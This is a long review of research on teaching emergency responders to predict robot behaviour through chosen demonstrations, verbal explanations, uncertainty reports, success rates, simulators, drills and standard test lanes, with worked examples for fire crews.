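Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed the results of 204, split into three equal groups. The first group watched a fixed set of demonstrations. The second also took tests and saw corrections. The third went through the full teaching loop, including remedial examples. Everyone then predicted the robot's route on six new maps in each of two games.

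| Teaching | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.24 |

Only the difference between demonstrations alone and the full loop was statistically significant (*p* = 0.027). The results for tests and corrections fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The study therefore supports the full loop over demonstrations alone, but can't show how much the remedial examples added.

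Most of the benefit came from the harder game, in which a robot could fetch a skateboard to make its later moves easier. Whether this was worthwhile depended on how far away the skateboard was and how far the robot still had to go. Mean regret in this game was 0.62 with demonstrations only and 0.33 with the full loop. A fire service might gain little from such an elaborate system if its robot follows one or two simple rules.

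The three groups went through the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the typical learner in the full loop didn't get more teaching than the typical learner in the other two groups. But people who kept making mistakes did get more, because the loop continued until they answered correctly. A fire service that adopted the method would have to allow for some crew members taking much longer than others.

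The groups rated their own understanding about the same, but in the skateboard game, people who were given tests and corrections without remedial examples found the teaching harder to use than people who only watched demonstrations. Some of them asked for more demonstrations. Learning that you are wrong and getting no further help is presumably frustrating, so an instructor who adds a quiz to a briefing should have extra examples ready for the questions that people get wrong.

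### Learning from wrong routes

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils an incorrect solution and ask them to find the mistake, and Narayan tried the same approach with robots in a 2025 thesis. The thesis describes an experiment by McLaren and colleagues in which pupils who corrected wrong answers about decimals did better on a later test than pupils who only solved problems.

All 39 participants watched the same demonstrations and worked on the same test maps. Fourteen predicted the robot's route, and 13 predicted the route and explained their prediction in writing. The other 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave the right route with their reasons. Everyone saw a correction after a wrong answer.

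Narayan took the wrong routes from answers people had given in earlier research by Lee and colleagues, choosing the most common one for each map. Where no single route was clearly the most common, Narayan looked for routes that suggested the same misunderstanding. For example, people had cut through the mud in two different places, but both routes suggested they thought mud counted as less than two moves. A fire service could build a similar collection from its own crews' test answers.

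Neither writing explanations nor correcting wrong routes had a significant effect on the number of correct predictions, straight after the lesson (*p* = 0.53) or 24 to 36 hours later (*p* = 0.87). The results for regret were similar. Narayan nevertheless concludes that the techniques seem to help people remember, because participants who had used them improved slightly on the retest. That conclusion is too strong for the data, because the trend was not statistically significant and people dropped out unevenly. Five of the 13 people who had only explained their predictions missed the second test, compared with two of the 14 who had written nothing. If the people who found the task hardest were the most likely to leave, the remaining group might appear to improve even if the writing had no effect.

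The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. Some participants wrote very brief or nonsensical explanations, so they may hardly have tried the technique. A crew in a classroom with an instructor might take it more seriously. The technique has worked in schools and costs little, so it is reasonable to try it on a training day, but not to rely on it.

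### From grid worlds to emergency scenes

Lee and colleagues and Narayan both used small grid worlds, in which a robot moves one square at a time and the learner can see the entire map. The researchers told participants which features affected the robot's reward, so participants only had to work out how much each one mattered. A firefighter watching a real robot turn back might not know whether it was reacting to heat, a weak signal, a low battery or a step it couldn't climb. The demonstrations would fit all of these explanations, and reasoning about how much each feature mattered wouldn't help until somebody told the firefighter which features to consider.

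The robot in the apartment block shows another difficulty. It gains 10 points per room and loses 1 per minute, and it must choose between searching two more rooms in eight minutes and driving out in four. Suppose a crew doesn't know the penalty for getting stuck, but sees the robot carry on when the risk of getting stuck is 10 per cent and turn back when it is 20 per cent. By the same reasoning as with the mud, the penalty must be between 80 and 160 points. The crew could then predict that the robot will carry on at a risk of 5 per cent and turn back at 30 per cent, but not what it will do at 15 per cent.

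Learners in the grid-world experiments could see a patch of mud, but a crew outside a building would have to guess the risk of getting stuck that a real robot's software estimates from its sensor data, such as 10 per cent. They might know the robot's priorities perfectly and still predict the wrong action. Demonstrations for a real robot would therefore have to teach people how it assesses its surroundings as well as its priorities, and the experiments did not test that.

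Choosing examples from either side of a decision boundary should still work for robots without a reward function. If a programmed rule sends a robot back at 30 per cent battery, an instructor can state the rule, then show the robot continuing at 32 per cent and turning round at 30. The instructor doesn't need particle filters or half-spaces to choose these examples.

The participants were online volunteers who faced no danger and had nobody waiting for their decision. Responders may be more motivated because their safety depends on predicting the robot correctly, but their ideas about how to search a building could make the chosen examples more useful or harder to accept. No published study appears to have tested the full teaching loop with emergency responders or with a physical robot.

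*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simpler kinds of information help people predict if a robot will succeed. In the study, 112 people recruited online watched videos of real robot arms doing kitchen tasks, such as moving a pot or closing an oven door. Before each video, they saw some combination of the robot's estimated success rate, its likely way of failing, and the same two facts about a similar task. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions, and with it they were right 61.9 per cent of the time.

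That is a poor result. The robots succeeded at about 66 per cent of attempts on average, so always predicting success would probably have been at least as accurate. The measure was rough, though, because the researchers inferred predictions from people's confidence ratings and counted a neutral rating as a prediction of failure. The "estimates" were also the robots' real success rates on those tasks, and estimates for a new task would be less accurate. The researchers caution that the findings may not apply to safety-critical tasks. Even an accurate success rate wouldn't show a crew what the robot will do when it fails.

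A simpler test with a physical robot had a more encouraging result. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a robot that used lights as a turn signal when it met people in a hallway. The robot got in people's way 90 per cent of the time when they had never seen the signal before. This fell to 20 per cent, without any instruction, when the person could see the robot make a turn with its signal on at the far end of the hallway before they met. Learning one signal is much easier than learning a whole policy, but a paramedic who meets a robot in a corridor mainly needs to know which way it will turn.

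## Explaining goals, abilities and failures in words

An instructor can tell a crew in one sentence that a robot's laser passes through glass, or that its camera misses three people in ten. The crew might watch the robot for weeks without learning either fact, although they can learn its turn signal by seeing it once. Words and numbers can also cover situations that nobody has filmed, but they are useful only if they are accurate and the crew can use them to predict what the robot will do.

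### Turning a robot's records into rules

An engineer who wrote a robot's rules by hand can read them out, but a learned policy may consist of millions of numbers that mean nothing to a firefighter. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, presented a system that describes a robot's policy in words and answers questions about it. They demonstrated it on hand-written rules and on policies learned by trial and error.

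This kind of method starts with a record of what the robot did in many situations. Engineers choose a list of yes-or-no facts about each situation, and software sorts the situations by whether the robot took a particular action. A procedure called Quine–McCluskey minimisation then finds the shortest combination of facts that separates the two groups, and a template turns that combination into a sentence.

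Suppose the facts for the apartment-block robot are low battery, lost signal and smoke. Each can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. The robot turned back in all four combinations with a low battery, and in the one where the battery was fine but it had lost its signal in smoke. The procedure shortens these five cases to "The robot turns back when its battery is low, or when it loses its signal in smoke."

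That sentence is easy to teach, but its accuracy depends on the record and the list of facts. If the robot never lost its signal in smoke while the engineers were recording, the shortest rule would be "turns back when its battery is low", and a crew would wrongly expect the robot to carry on after losing its signal in smoke. If the robot was reacting to heat, but heat wasn't on the list, the rule would mention smoke instead and fail in a room full of cold smoke.

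*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* extends the approach to teams in which each robot acts on its own limited view. Such robots may finish their tasks in a different order each time, so the explanations distinguish events that must happen from those that might. For example, an explanation might read, "Robot 2 must clear the door before robot 4 can reach the victim. Robot 1 may also need to put out the fire."

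In one of its experiments, 20 people read summaries of which robots would do which tasks, and in what order. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they read a separate diagram for each robot. In the other experiment, 21 people answered questions about four simulated search-and-rescue robots, including whether the robots would complete a task on a new map. They did much better with the "must" and "may" explanations than with an adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method. But the adaptation was a weak baseline, because the original method was designed for a single robot and the adapted version couldn't express uncertainty. Participants could also see the explanations as they answered, so the results don't show what a crew would remember from a briefing.

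An explanation can also be useless if it lists too many conditions that only might hold. For a simulated search with nine robots, the method found nine conditions that had to hold for a task and two that might. A person could learn these 11. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the method found no conditions that had to hold and 153 that might.

Language models can write summaries without reducing behaviour to yes-or-no facts. In *SySLLM*, an earlier version of *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 runs of each of seven programs moving through small simulated rooms. Software described every step in words, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised the record. According to one summary, a program avoided obstacles reliably when its path was clear but sometimes made unnecessary turns when the obstacles were close together, which is the kind of warning a crew could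 use.

The summaries largely agreed with those of six experts. People preferred the summaries to video clips and identified a program at least as well with them, though identifying a program is easier than predicting what it will do next. Even a badly chosen clip shows something the robot really did, but the researchers warn that a language model may oversimplify a policy or invent something plausible. Newer models probably make these mistakes less often, but an instructor would still have to check every sentence against the record.

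### Telling people what the robot values

An instructor can state a robot's priorities and explain what they mean for the crew, instead of leaving learners to infer them, as Narayan did.

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes a simulated scout robot that surveys a building and tells its human partner whether it is safe. If the robot reports danger, the partner can put on protective gear, which takes time. The robot's reward function balances the partner's health against this delay.

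Suppose the gear takes one minute to put on and prevents any injury, and the partner always follows the robot's advice. The robot loses 1 point per minute and 100 points if the partner is injured. If *p* is the chance of danger, the robot loses 1 point by reporting "dangerous" and an average of 100*p* points by reporting "safe". It therefore reports "dangerous" whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. For a second robot that loses only 5 points for an injury, the threshold is 20 per cent. In a building with a 10 per cent chance of danger, the first robot would report "dangerous" and the second would report "safe", even with identical sensors.

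Few people would work out a robot's safety threshold from a list of weights while standing outside a building. An instructor can calculate it beforehand and tell the crew, "This robot calls a building safe only if it estimates the chance of danger to be below 1 per cent." The crew still has to know how accurately the robot estimates that chance, which the weights don't show.

### Correcting the commander's map

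A commander who knows a robot's rules and priorities may still find its route baffling if the robot has a different map. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) studies explanations that correct the person's model until the robot's plan makes sense. It defines the problem using the robot's model, the person's model and a cost.

- *M*<sub>R</sub> is the robot's model: the map, abilities and goals it uses to plan.
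- *M*<sub>H</sub> is what the person believes the robot's model to be.
- *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π according to model *M*, for example in minutes.

The robot chooses π\*, the cheapest plan according to *M*<sub>R</sub>. This plan looks wrong to the person if some other plan is cheaper according to *M*<sub>H</sub>. An explanation is a set of corrections, *E*, that turns *M*<sub>H</sub> into an updated model *M*′<sub>H</sub>. It is complete if

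*C*(π\*, *M*′<sub>H</sub>) = min<sub>π</sub> *C*(π, *M*′<sub>H</sub>)

An explanation is complete when the person can no longer find a better plan than the robot's. The smallest correction is the complete explanation with the fewest items.

Suppose a robot has to reach a room at the back of a damaged building. The commander has the original floor plan, and the robot has mapped the damage.

| Route | Commander's map | Robot's map |
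|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | Open, 3 minutes | Blocked by rubble |
| Kitchen | Closed off by a wall | Open through a fallen wall, 6 minutes |
| Back stairs | Open, 8 minutes | Open, 8 minutes |
| Side passage | Dry, 4 minutes, but behind a locked door | Door open, but passage flooded |

The robot avoids the corridor and heads for the kitchen, which looks both unnecessary and impossible to the commander. The robot could report all four differences between the two maps, but two of them come from the side passage, which doesn't affect the decision.

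If the robot reports only that the kitchen wall has fallen, the commander will understand that the route through the kitchen is possible but still think the corridor is three minutes faster. The smallest complete explanation is "The kitchen wall has fallen, and rubble blocks the corridor." Once both changes are on the commander's map, the kitchen is the fastest route.

The robot could also choose a plan that needs less explaining. The back stairs take two minutes longer than the kitchen, but the robot could explain that route to the commander with only one correction, "Rubble blocks the corridor". The delay might be worthwhile if the radio link is poor.

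Later information can undermine a short explanation. If the robot then reports that the side door is open, a commander who hasn't been told about the flooding may conclude that the robot should have gone that way. Chakraborti and colleagues also define explanations that remain valid whatever the robot explains afterwards. These contain more information, and the researchers didn't test them.

### What happened when people played the commander

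In the first of two experiments, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on a teammate's map. The 12 with no limit on information mostly marked every difference between the maps, while the 10 who had to use as little as possible mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. The researchers had told everyone to explain by marking the map, so the experiment can't show that people would naturally explain a plan this way. Some students also wrote notes comparing the cost of the robot's route with that of the alternatives.

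In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They could ask for an explanation first. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation.

The great majority of people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. But people didn't ask for one in about 40 per cent of cases where the plan was not the best one on their own map. The scoring doesn't explain this well. A correct answer earned 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking raised a person's expected score if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. Chakraborti and colleagues think that people often couldn't work out the best route themselves and so didn't realise that anything needed explaining.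 People also asked for an explanation in about a third of cases where the plan was already the best one on their map.

Participants received these explanations during the task, and a crew can't learn beforehand which walls will fall. But the definition treats all differences alike, including mistaken beliefs about what the robot can do. If the commander expects the robot to use the back stairs because nobody has said it can't climb them, an instructor could correct that belief months before the fire.

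The method also requires the robot, or the instructor, to know what the person believes. In the experiments, the software had an exact copy of the participant's map. Later research allowed for uncertainty about the person's beliefs, but an instructor can reduce that uncertainty more directly with a prediction test.

### Reporting uncertainty and sensor readings

Wang and colleagues tested explanations of a different kind with their scout robot. They recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 140, only one of whom had taken part in real reconnaissance or rescue missions. Each person carried out three missions in which they searched eight buildings with the robot. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without protective gear was fatally injured, and the team had to restart the mission.

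Some people had a robot that was always right. Others had one that occasionally called a dangerous building safe because its faulty camera had missed gunmen. Each person's robot gave one of three kinds of report.

- **Recommendation only:** the robot said whether it considered the building safe.
- **Probability:** it added how confident it was, for example 78 per cent.
- **Sensor readings:** it added what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

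With the faultless robot, the explanations made no significant difference. With the faulty one, they made a large difference.

| People with the faulty robot | Recommendation only | With probability | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |

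Both explanations significantly improved everything in the table except how often people followed the recommendations. The robot was wrong about 17 per cent of the time, so someone who always followed it would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. People given an explanation were right more often than that, while people given none were right less often, presumably because they had lost confidence in the robot but couldn't tell which reports to doubt.

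The trust ratings are harder to interpret. People who saw probabilities trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the faultless one (6.15 and 6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the faulty robot more useful, so people had good reason to trust it more.

People who saw only probabilities also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage doesn't show how it made them. They could learn to ignore reports below, say, 75 per cent, but they couldn't tell that the camera was the problem. Someone who saw the sensor readings might notice that the camera reported an empty room while the microphone picked up hostile voices. The researchers measured understanding only by asking people to rate their own, so nobody knows whether participants worked out that the camera was at fault.

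All these explanations arrived during the mission, when reading them took attention. But the researchers' software could also produce a sentence suited to a briefing: "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." They didn't include that sentence in the experiment.

A crew could use such a figure to interpret a report of an empty room. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a room contains a survivor, and the robot misses 30 per cent of survivors but never raises a false alarm. If the robot reports nobody, the chance that someone is there is

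0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7 per cent

If the robot reports ten rooms empty, and each has a 7 per cent chance of containing a survivor, there is about an even chance that at least one of them does (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52), assuming the robot's errors are independent. For a single room, 7 per cent may sound low enough to move on. An instructor should probably teach the result for ten rooms, because few people would guess it from the 30 per cent.

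An early warning also has to describe when the robot fails. In an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people received an explanation of an automated aid's errors before they started using it. Wang and colleagues point out that this explanation wasn't designed to help people decide which recommendations to doubt, and argue that it served more as an excuse for the aid's errors. Telling a fire crew that the camera sometimes makes mistakes would probably have the same effect, but if they know that it misses people lying under blankets, they know where to look again.

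MIRIAM, the assistant that Chiyah Garcia and colleagues built, answers questions from an operator with several robots. It tracks each robot's condition and can explain, for instance, that one with a low battery can't inspect an area. It can also recommend which robot to send. Its answers depend on up-to-date reports from the robots, so they become less reliable when a link fails.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues reported that explanations given during vehicle missions slightly improved operators' understanding. They have also used the MIRIAM assistant to help train operators, but do not report whether this improved operators' predictions. This seems worth testing, because trainees could question the assistant about recorded missions without neglecting a real one.

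### How people read a success rate

Robots increasingly run on foundation models, which learn from many tasks and can attempt new ones. Nobody can write out all the rules of such a robot, so its developers usually report how often it succeeds. In the kitchen-task experiment by Sheidlower and colleagues, an estimated success rate was the only information that significantly improved people's predictions, though not by much.

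People were also rather easily convinced that the robot would succeed. When they were most confident, its average success rate was only about 76 per cent.

Some success rates also come from very few attempts. The researchers give the example of a robot that succeeded in four of five attempts, or 80 per cent. A robot that really succeeds only half the time would do at least that well in about 19 per cent of five-attempt tests. A briefing should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the percentage.

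Most people also thought descriptions of likely failures, such as the robot picking up the wrong object, were useful. The descriptions covered what a failure would look like but not when to expect one, which may be why they didn't improve predictions. Someone who knows a robot may drop a vase can still stand ready to catch it, but the experiment didn't measure that benefit.

Participants also wanted to know how serious a failure would be and whether the robot could recover. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. One of them asked whether a failure would hurt anyone or damage anything. A responder would need to know this too, but a success rate doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones.

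People in the online experiment read the figures before each task, so the experiment was closer to a briefing than Wang and colleagues' mission reports were. But they could also look at the figures while making their judgments, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would remember them at a fire.

### Why 75 per cent accuracy says so little

Ruan and colleagues surveyed 22 emergency responders in eight countries about the labels that a robot's software gives to the things around it, such as "victim", "obstacle" or "hazardous material". On average, responders wanted 67.8 per cent accuracy before they would find the labels useful and 74.6 per cent before they would trust them, so many would use a label as a hint before they trusted it.

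Responders' views differed, and these averages cover only the 20 of 22 who gave a figure. One of the others would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the labels were. The other thought the requirement depended on the situation, but that such a system should outperform human perception. The survey was also hypothetical, and most responders already viewed robots positively. A fire service shouldn't adopt 75 per cent as a safety standard on this evidence.

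A larger problem is that one average doesn't show when the robot fails. Suppose two robots each label 100 objects, 80 in clear air and 20 in smoke.

| | Correct in clear air | Correct in smoke | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot unaffected by smoke | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Robot that can't work in smoke | 75 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 75% |

Both robots just meet the responders' average requirement. But if 80 of the next 100 objects are in smoke, the first robot will still be right about 75 per cent of the time, and the second about 19 per cent. The second robot is the better choice in clear air, if its crew knows to ignore it in smoke.

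The average also treats every mistake alike. If a building contains 97 pieces of furniture and three people, software that labels everything "furniture" is 97 per cent accurate but misses all three people. A crew would learn more from separate figures for the mistakes that matter, such as "finds nine out of ten people in clear air and four out of ten in smoke". The responder who would accept any level of accuracy, as long as its reliability was known, was asking for something like this.

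### Letting people make the robot fail

A crew can use the figures for a condition only if it can recognise that condition. Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems*, taught people to recognise such conditions by having them cause failures themselves and giving them a short explanation of each failure.

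For navigation, participants used a tabletop model of a hospital with a small 3D-printed robot inside. A tablet showed the robot's simulated laser beams and a bar chart of the distances they measured. An experimenter placed the robot at two similar corners, and participants could see that both produced the same chart, so the robot could not distinguish them by laser. They also saw the laser miss a glass door and a table with thin legs.

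For object detection, participants tried to stop a camera system from recognising a wet-floor sign. They moved the camera too far away or to an odd angle, changed the lighting, hid part of the sign, or surrounded it with similar objects.

In the test, participants looked at pictures of new situations and predicted which would cause a failure, then chose the reason and the best remedy. The questions about reasons and remedies would reveal a misunderstanding if a firefighter foresaw that a robot would hit a glass door, but blamed poor lighting and wrongly expected a lamp to help.

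The lessons improved people's understanding of navigation failures. The hands-on version worked better than a website that replaced the activities with videos. Balali and colleagues think causing the failures helped people learn. However, an experimenter was in the room for the hands-on sessions and only on a video call for the website sessions, which may have affected how much attention people paid.

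Before the lesson, people were good at spotting object-detection failures when they saw pictures of the situations. An instructor may get better answers by showing a crew a photograph of a dark, cluttered room than by asking when a camera might fail. Testing a crew this way before the lesson could also save time by showing what the crew doesn't need to be taught.

This experiment comes closest of those described here to training before deployment, because people learned first and then faced new situations. The four hands-on laser activities took less than nine minutes in total. But the test followed immediately, and nobody had to predict what a full-sized robot would do or act on that prediction. A fire service could try the same exercise by putting its own robot in front of a glass door, although an instructor can stage only known failures.

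## Practising with robots in simulators and drills

A crew that has seen its robot's laser miss a glass door knows one of the robot's weaknesses. At a fire, the operator would have to recognise the same failure on a small screen, tell the commander what it means and decide whether to take over. A briefing can describe these tasks, but a crew has to practise them to find out whether it can do them.

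### What practice adds

Most of the learners in the experiments on chosen examples saw the robot and the whole map from above, but an operator sees only what the robot's cameras show. If the camera is 30 centimetres from the floor, a doorstep can hide half a room, and a fallen chair can look like a wall. Trainees can get used to this by driving the robot with their backs to it, then walking the same route and comparing it with what they thought they saw.

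Practice also teaches timing. According to Fire Apparatus Magazine, the Thermite RS3 firefighting robot in Los Angeles weighs 3,500 pounds (about 1,600 kilograms) and has a top speed of 8 miles per hour (about 3.6 metres per second). If a stop command took half a second to arrive, the robot at top speed would travel another 1.8 metres before it began to brake. A firefighter who has watched this from behind a barrier will probably judge a safe distance better than one who has only read the figures.

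Crews also need to practise for failures they would rarely meet at work. If a robot lost contact on one mission in 20, as in the invented comparison of operators A and B, a department would need 45 missions to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once (1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90). At the Los Angeles robot's average of about 13 fires a year, that would take about three and a half years, whereas an instructor can simulate the failure ten times in a morning by switching off a radio.

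A simulator also lets crews send a robot down a lift shaft without risking a real one. But it teaches only the behaviour programmed into it. If the simulated robot stops when it loses contact and the real one drives back, the crew will get into the habit of making the wrong prediction. It is safest to use a simulator that runs the robot's own software and to repeat a few of the exercises with the real robot.

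Finally, crew members have to practise their own jobs: watching the robot's reports, passing them to the commander, and keeping other firefighters out of the robot's way. The Brisbane operator who left the mannequin's image unopened for about ten minutes understood the robots well, but needed a colleague to look at the pictures.

### The Miami drill

In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004) observed five people operating remotely driven robots during a 16-hour search and rescue exercise. The operators had received 20 minutes of awareness training, which introduces people to equipment but gives them little time to become good at using it.

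The robot was stationary about half the time. The operators spent more time working out its state and surroundings than navigating, and they had trouble making sense of the camera's view. They made up for this partly by talking to teammates, who could tell them more about the place and help them plan the search.

An operator may have to stop the robot to look for a hand in the rubble, so time spent stationary isn't necessarily wasted. The study also had no group with longer training, so it can't show that 20 minutes was too short. And it had only five participants. Even if all five had struggled, the share of all operators who would struggle could still be only 60 or 70 per cent.

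The operators' trouble with the camera's view probably applies to autonomous robots too, because a low camera in a dark, broken space shows the same picture whether a person or software is driving. It might even be worse with an autonomous robot, because a person who is steering knows that the robot has just turned left, whereas someone who looks up at the screen after a minute has to work out where it has gone.

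The finding about stopping is less likely to carry over to autonomous robots. A remotely driven robot usually stops because its operator wants to look or think. An autonomous robot may stop because it is calculating a new route, has lost its signal or jammed a track, and it may drive on when the operator wants a longer look. Nobody in the Miami exercise had to tell these stops apart, so the drill doesn't show whether 20 minutes would be enough to teach people to predict an autonomous robot.

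### Exchanging roles with a robot

Members of human teams sometimes learn a colleague's job by doing it for a while, which trainers call cross-training. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with a person and an industrial robot. The person's job was to place screws, and the robot's was to drill them in. Some people may want to place every screw before any drilling starts, while others may want the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in position.

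The training took place in a virtual environment and worked as follows.

1. The person placed the screws and the robot drilled, as in the real task. The robot's software recorded which action the person tended to take next.
2. They exchanged roles, so that the robot placed the screws and the person drilled. The person's choices showed the robot when that person would want it to drill.
3. The software updated the robot's policy, and they repeated both steps.
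4. The person then did the task with a physical robot.

The experiment involved 36 people. Some exchanged roles with the robot, while a comparison group trained it by rating each of its actions good, bad or neutral. In the final task, those who had exchanged roles spent 71 per cent more time working simultaneously with the robot and 41 per cent less time waiting for it. They also trusted it more.

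These effects are large, but they don't show that people got better at predicting a robot. The robot was also learning, and it may have worked better with people because it had a clearer record of what they wanted. The experiment also compared exchanging roles only with another way of training the robot, so it can't show whether exchanging roles works better than a briefing or ordinary practice.

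A fire service might not want a robot that learns one operator's preferences. The robot may surprise the operator on the next shift, and a firefighter in the corridor could not predict it without knowing who had trained it. Lost-link behaviour in particular should be the same for every operator.

A crew could still use the human half of the method with a robot whose policy is fixed. A trainee would play the robot, seeing only its camera feed and following a card with its rules, while a colleague gave the commands. When the colleague stopped giving commands, the trainee would have to follow the rule for lost contact, even with a survivor visible in the next room. Nikolaidis and Shah's results don't show whether this would improve predictions, but it is easy enough to try and would quickly reveal rules that a crew finds hard to believe.

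### More reflection, but no better mental models

In *Effectiveness of Mental Model-Based Training for Complex System Operators*, Lin, Bai and Hao accept that cross-training is one of the most effective ways to improve mental models, but argue that it is impractical for specialists who run a complex system because they don't have time to learn four colleagues' jobs. They tested a two-hour alternative with 46 men who ran a payment company's data centre in China. The study did not involve robots, but the operators faced a similar problem. When the system failed, five people who each looked after one part of it had to work out the cause together.

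Before the training, every operator looked at ten fault reports, two at a time, and judged whether each pair was related. Software turned the answers into a diagram of how that operator thought the faults were connected. The researchers scored each mental model by its similarity to the experts' answers, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no similarity.

In the first hour of training, operators studied their own diagrams and compared them with a diagram that combined their team's answers. In the second hour, the team discussed the differences, produced a joint diagram and compared it with the experts' version. The 23 trained operators then worked a month of rotating shifts. The other 23 received no training.

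The trained operators liked the sessions, rating them 4.31 out of 5 on average. They also reported reflecting on their work significantly more often over the previous month than the others did. They reported learning from colleagues more often too, but the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level on only one of the three questions about this.

Their mental models, however, were no better.

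| Average similarity to the experts' answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained operators | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Untrained operators | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Both groups are unlikely to have forgotten nearly everything they knew in about two months. The second test used a different set of faults, and almost nobody's answers resembled the experts'. A test on which everyone scores close to zero can't show whether training helped, as Lin and colleagues partly acknowledge. They also suggest that a single two-hour session may not have been enough.

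The increase in reflection is uncertain as well. The researchers trained the operators who were about to start rotating shifts and compared them with colleagues on regular hours, rather than assigning people to the groups at random. People on shift in a five-person team may have had more reason to ask colleagues for help, with or without training.

An instructor who wants to know whether a drill has improved a crew's predictions can write two sets of questions. Half the crew answers set A before the drill and set B after it, and the other half answers them in the opposite order. If set B is much harder, it will lower the "before" scores as much as the "after" scores.

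### Whether experience needs an explanation

*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch experiment in which people learned about simulated robots by working with them, whereas the data-centre operators talked about their system away from their work. The researchers varied whether the robots gave reasons, to find out whether the experience was enough without them.

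A robot's refusal can be hard to interpret. Suppose a firefighter asks a robot to clear some rubble and it declines. The robot may be bad at clearing rubble, too far away or busy, or its software may rate another robot as better suited to the job. The firefighter should respond differently in each case but can't tell from the refusal which one applies.

Participants worked with two software agents in each of two simulations. In one, the team checked a damaged ship for fires, leaks and broken systems. In the other, it searched collapsed buildings, with the agents clearing the entrances and the human treating the victims. Team members could ask one another to take over a task. Each participant worked through four increasingly difficult scenarios in each simulation. The agents explained their requests and refusals in only one of the two simulations.

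Afterwards, participants answered questions about new scenarios, such as whether one agent would accept another's request and why. The researchers analysed the answers of 36 people.

| | Agents explained | Agents did not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for predicting requests and replies | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Valid reasons given per person | 7.67 | 4.67 |
| Mentions of workload per person | 1.00 | 0.47 |

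The difference in prediction scores was statistically significant (p = 0.030). The mentions of workload suggest that the explanations helped because participants couldn't see how many tasks each agent had waiting, though they could see where it was and how well it did a job. People could learn which agent was best at which task by watching, and explanations had no significant effect on that knowledge.

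This suggests that during a drill, instructors should explain what the crew can't see, such as the robot's task list or its estimate of the battery power it needs to return. The crew can find out for themselves how fast it climbs stairs.

People were about equally sure of their predictions with and without explanations. Nor did explanations make the teamwork feel smoother. (The paper contradicts itself on whether explanations affected mental effort. The table lists a significant effect, while the text reports none.)

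The prediction score gave one point for a correct yes or no and further points for correct reasons. People who heard the agents' reasons could repeat them, so part of the improvement may come from giving better reasons and not from predicting more accurately. Average scores were 74 per cent with explanations and 60 per cent without. The averages for the two simulations differed by almost as much, but that difference wasn't significant. The study had only 36 participants, so the main result needs repeating.

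The participants could see every agent throughout, which a crew outside a building can't do, and they were tested straight after the task. Even so, this is useful evidence for a training day because people received the explanations during practice, when nobody was in danger, and applied what they had learned to new situations.

Schadd and colleagues also ran the ship simulation with five software agents and no humans. Teams whose agents could exchange tasks and knew one another's skills perfectly finished the easier version in 46 per cent less time than teams that kept to a fixed division of work. The researchers conclude that exchanging tasks helps if the partners know one another's skills accurately. But they didn't run a team with inaccurate knowledge, so the simulation can't show how much worse a team would do if its agents misjudged one another's skills.

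### Standard test lanes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has broken emergency missions down into small tasks that a robot and its operator can repeat. Agencies build these tasks as test lanes, which are short courses of ramps, obstacles or targets. The lanes have the same dimensions everywhere, so agencies can compare scores from different cities. NIST's task categories include mobility, dexterity, sensing, radio communication and autonomy.

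In one dexterity test from NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021), an operator uses a robot's gripper to touch targets with a peg or insert the peg into oversized holes. The operator must not see the robot, and can simply face away from it. Trainees therefore have to work from the robot's viewpoint, which the Miami operators found so difficult. The same test can measure the robot's reach or the operator's skill, depending on whether the examiner changes the robot or the operator.

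Agencies can repeat the tests to track what NIST calls "very perishable skills" over time and to compare squads. More than 250 civilian and military bomb technicians have used the ground robot tests.

Occupational Health & Safety's *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods* (2016) reports a plan by ASTM, a standards organisation, to double its set of 15 standard tests for response robots. The new tests would include some for the reliability of assistive and autonomous behaviours and some for operators' proficiency.

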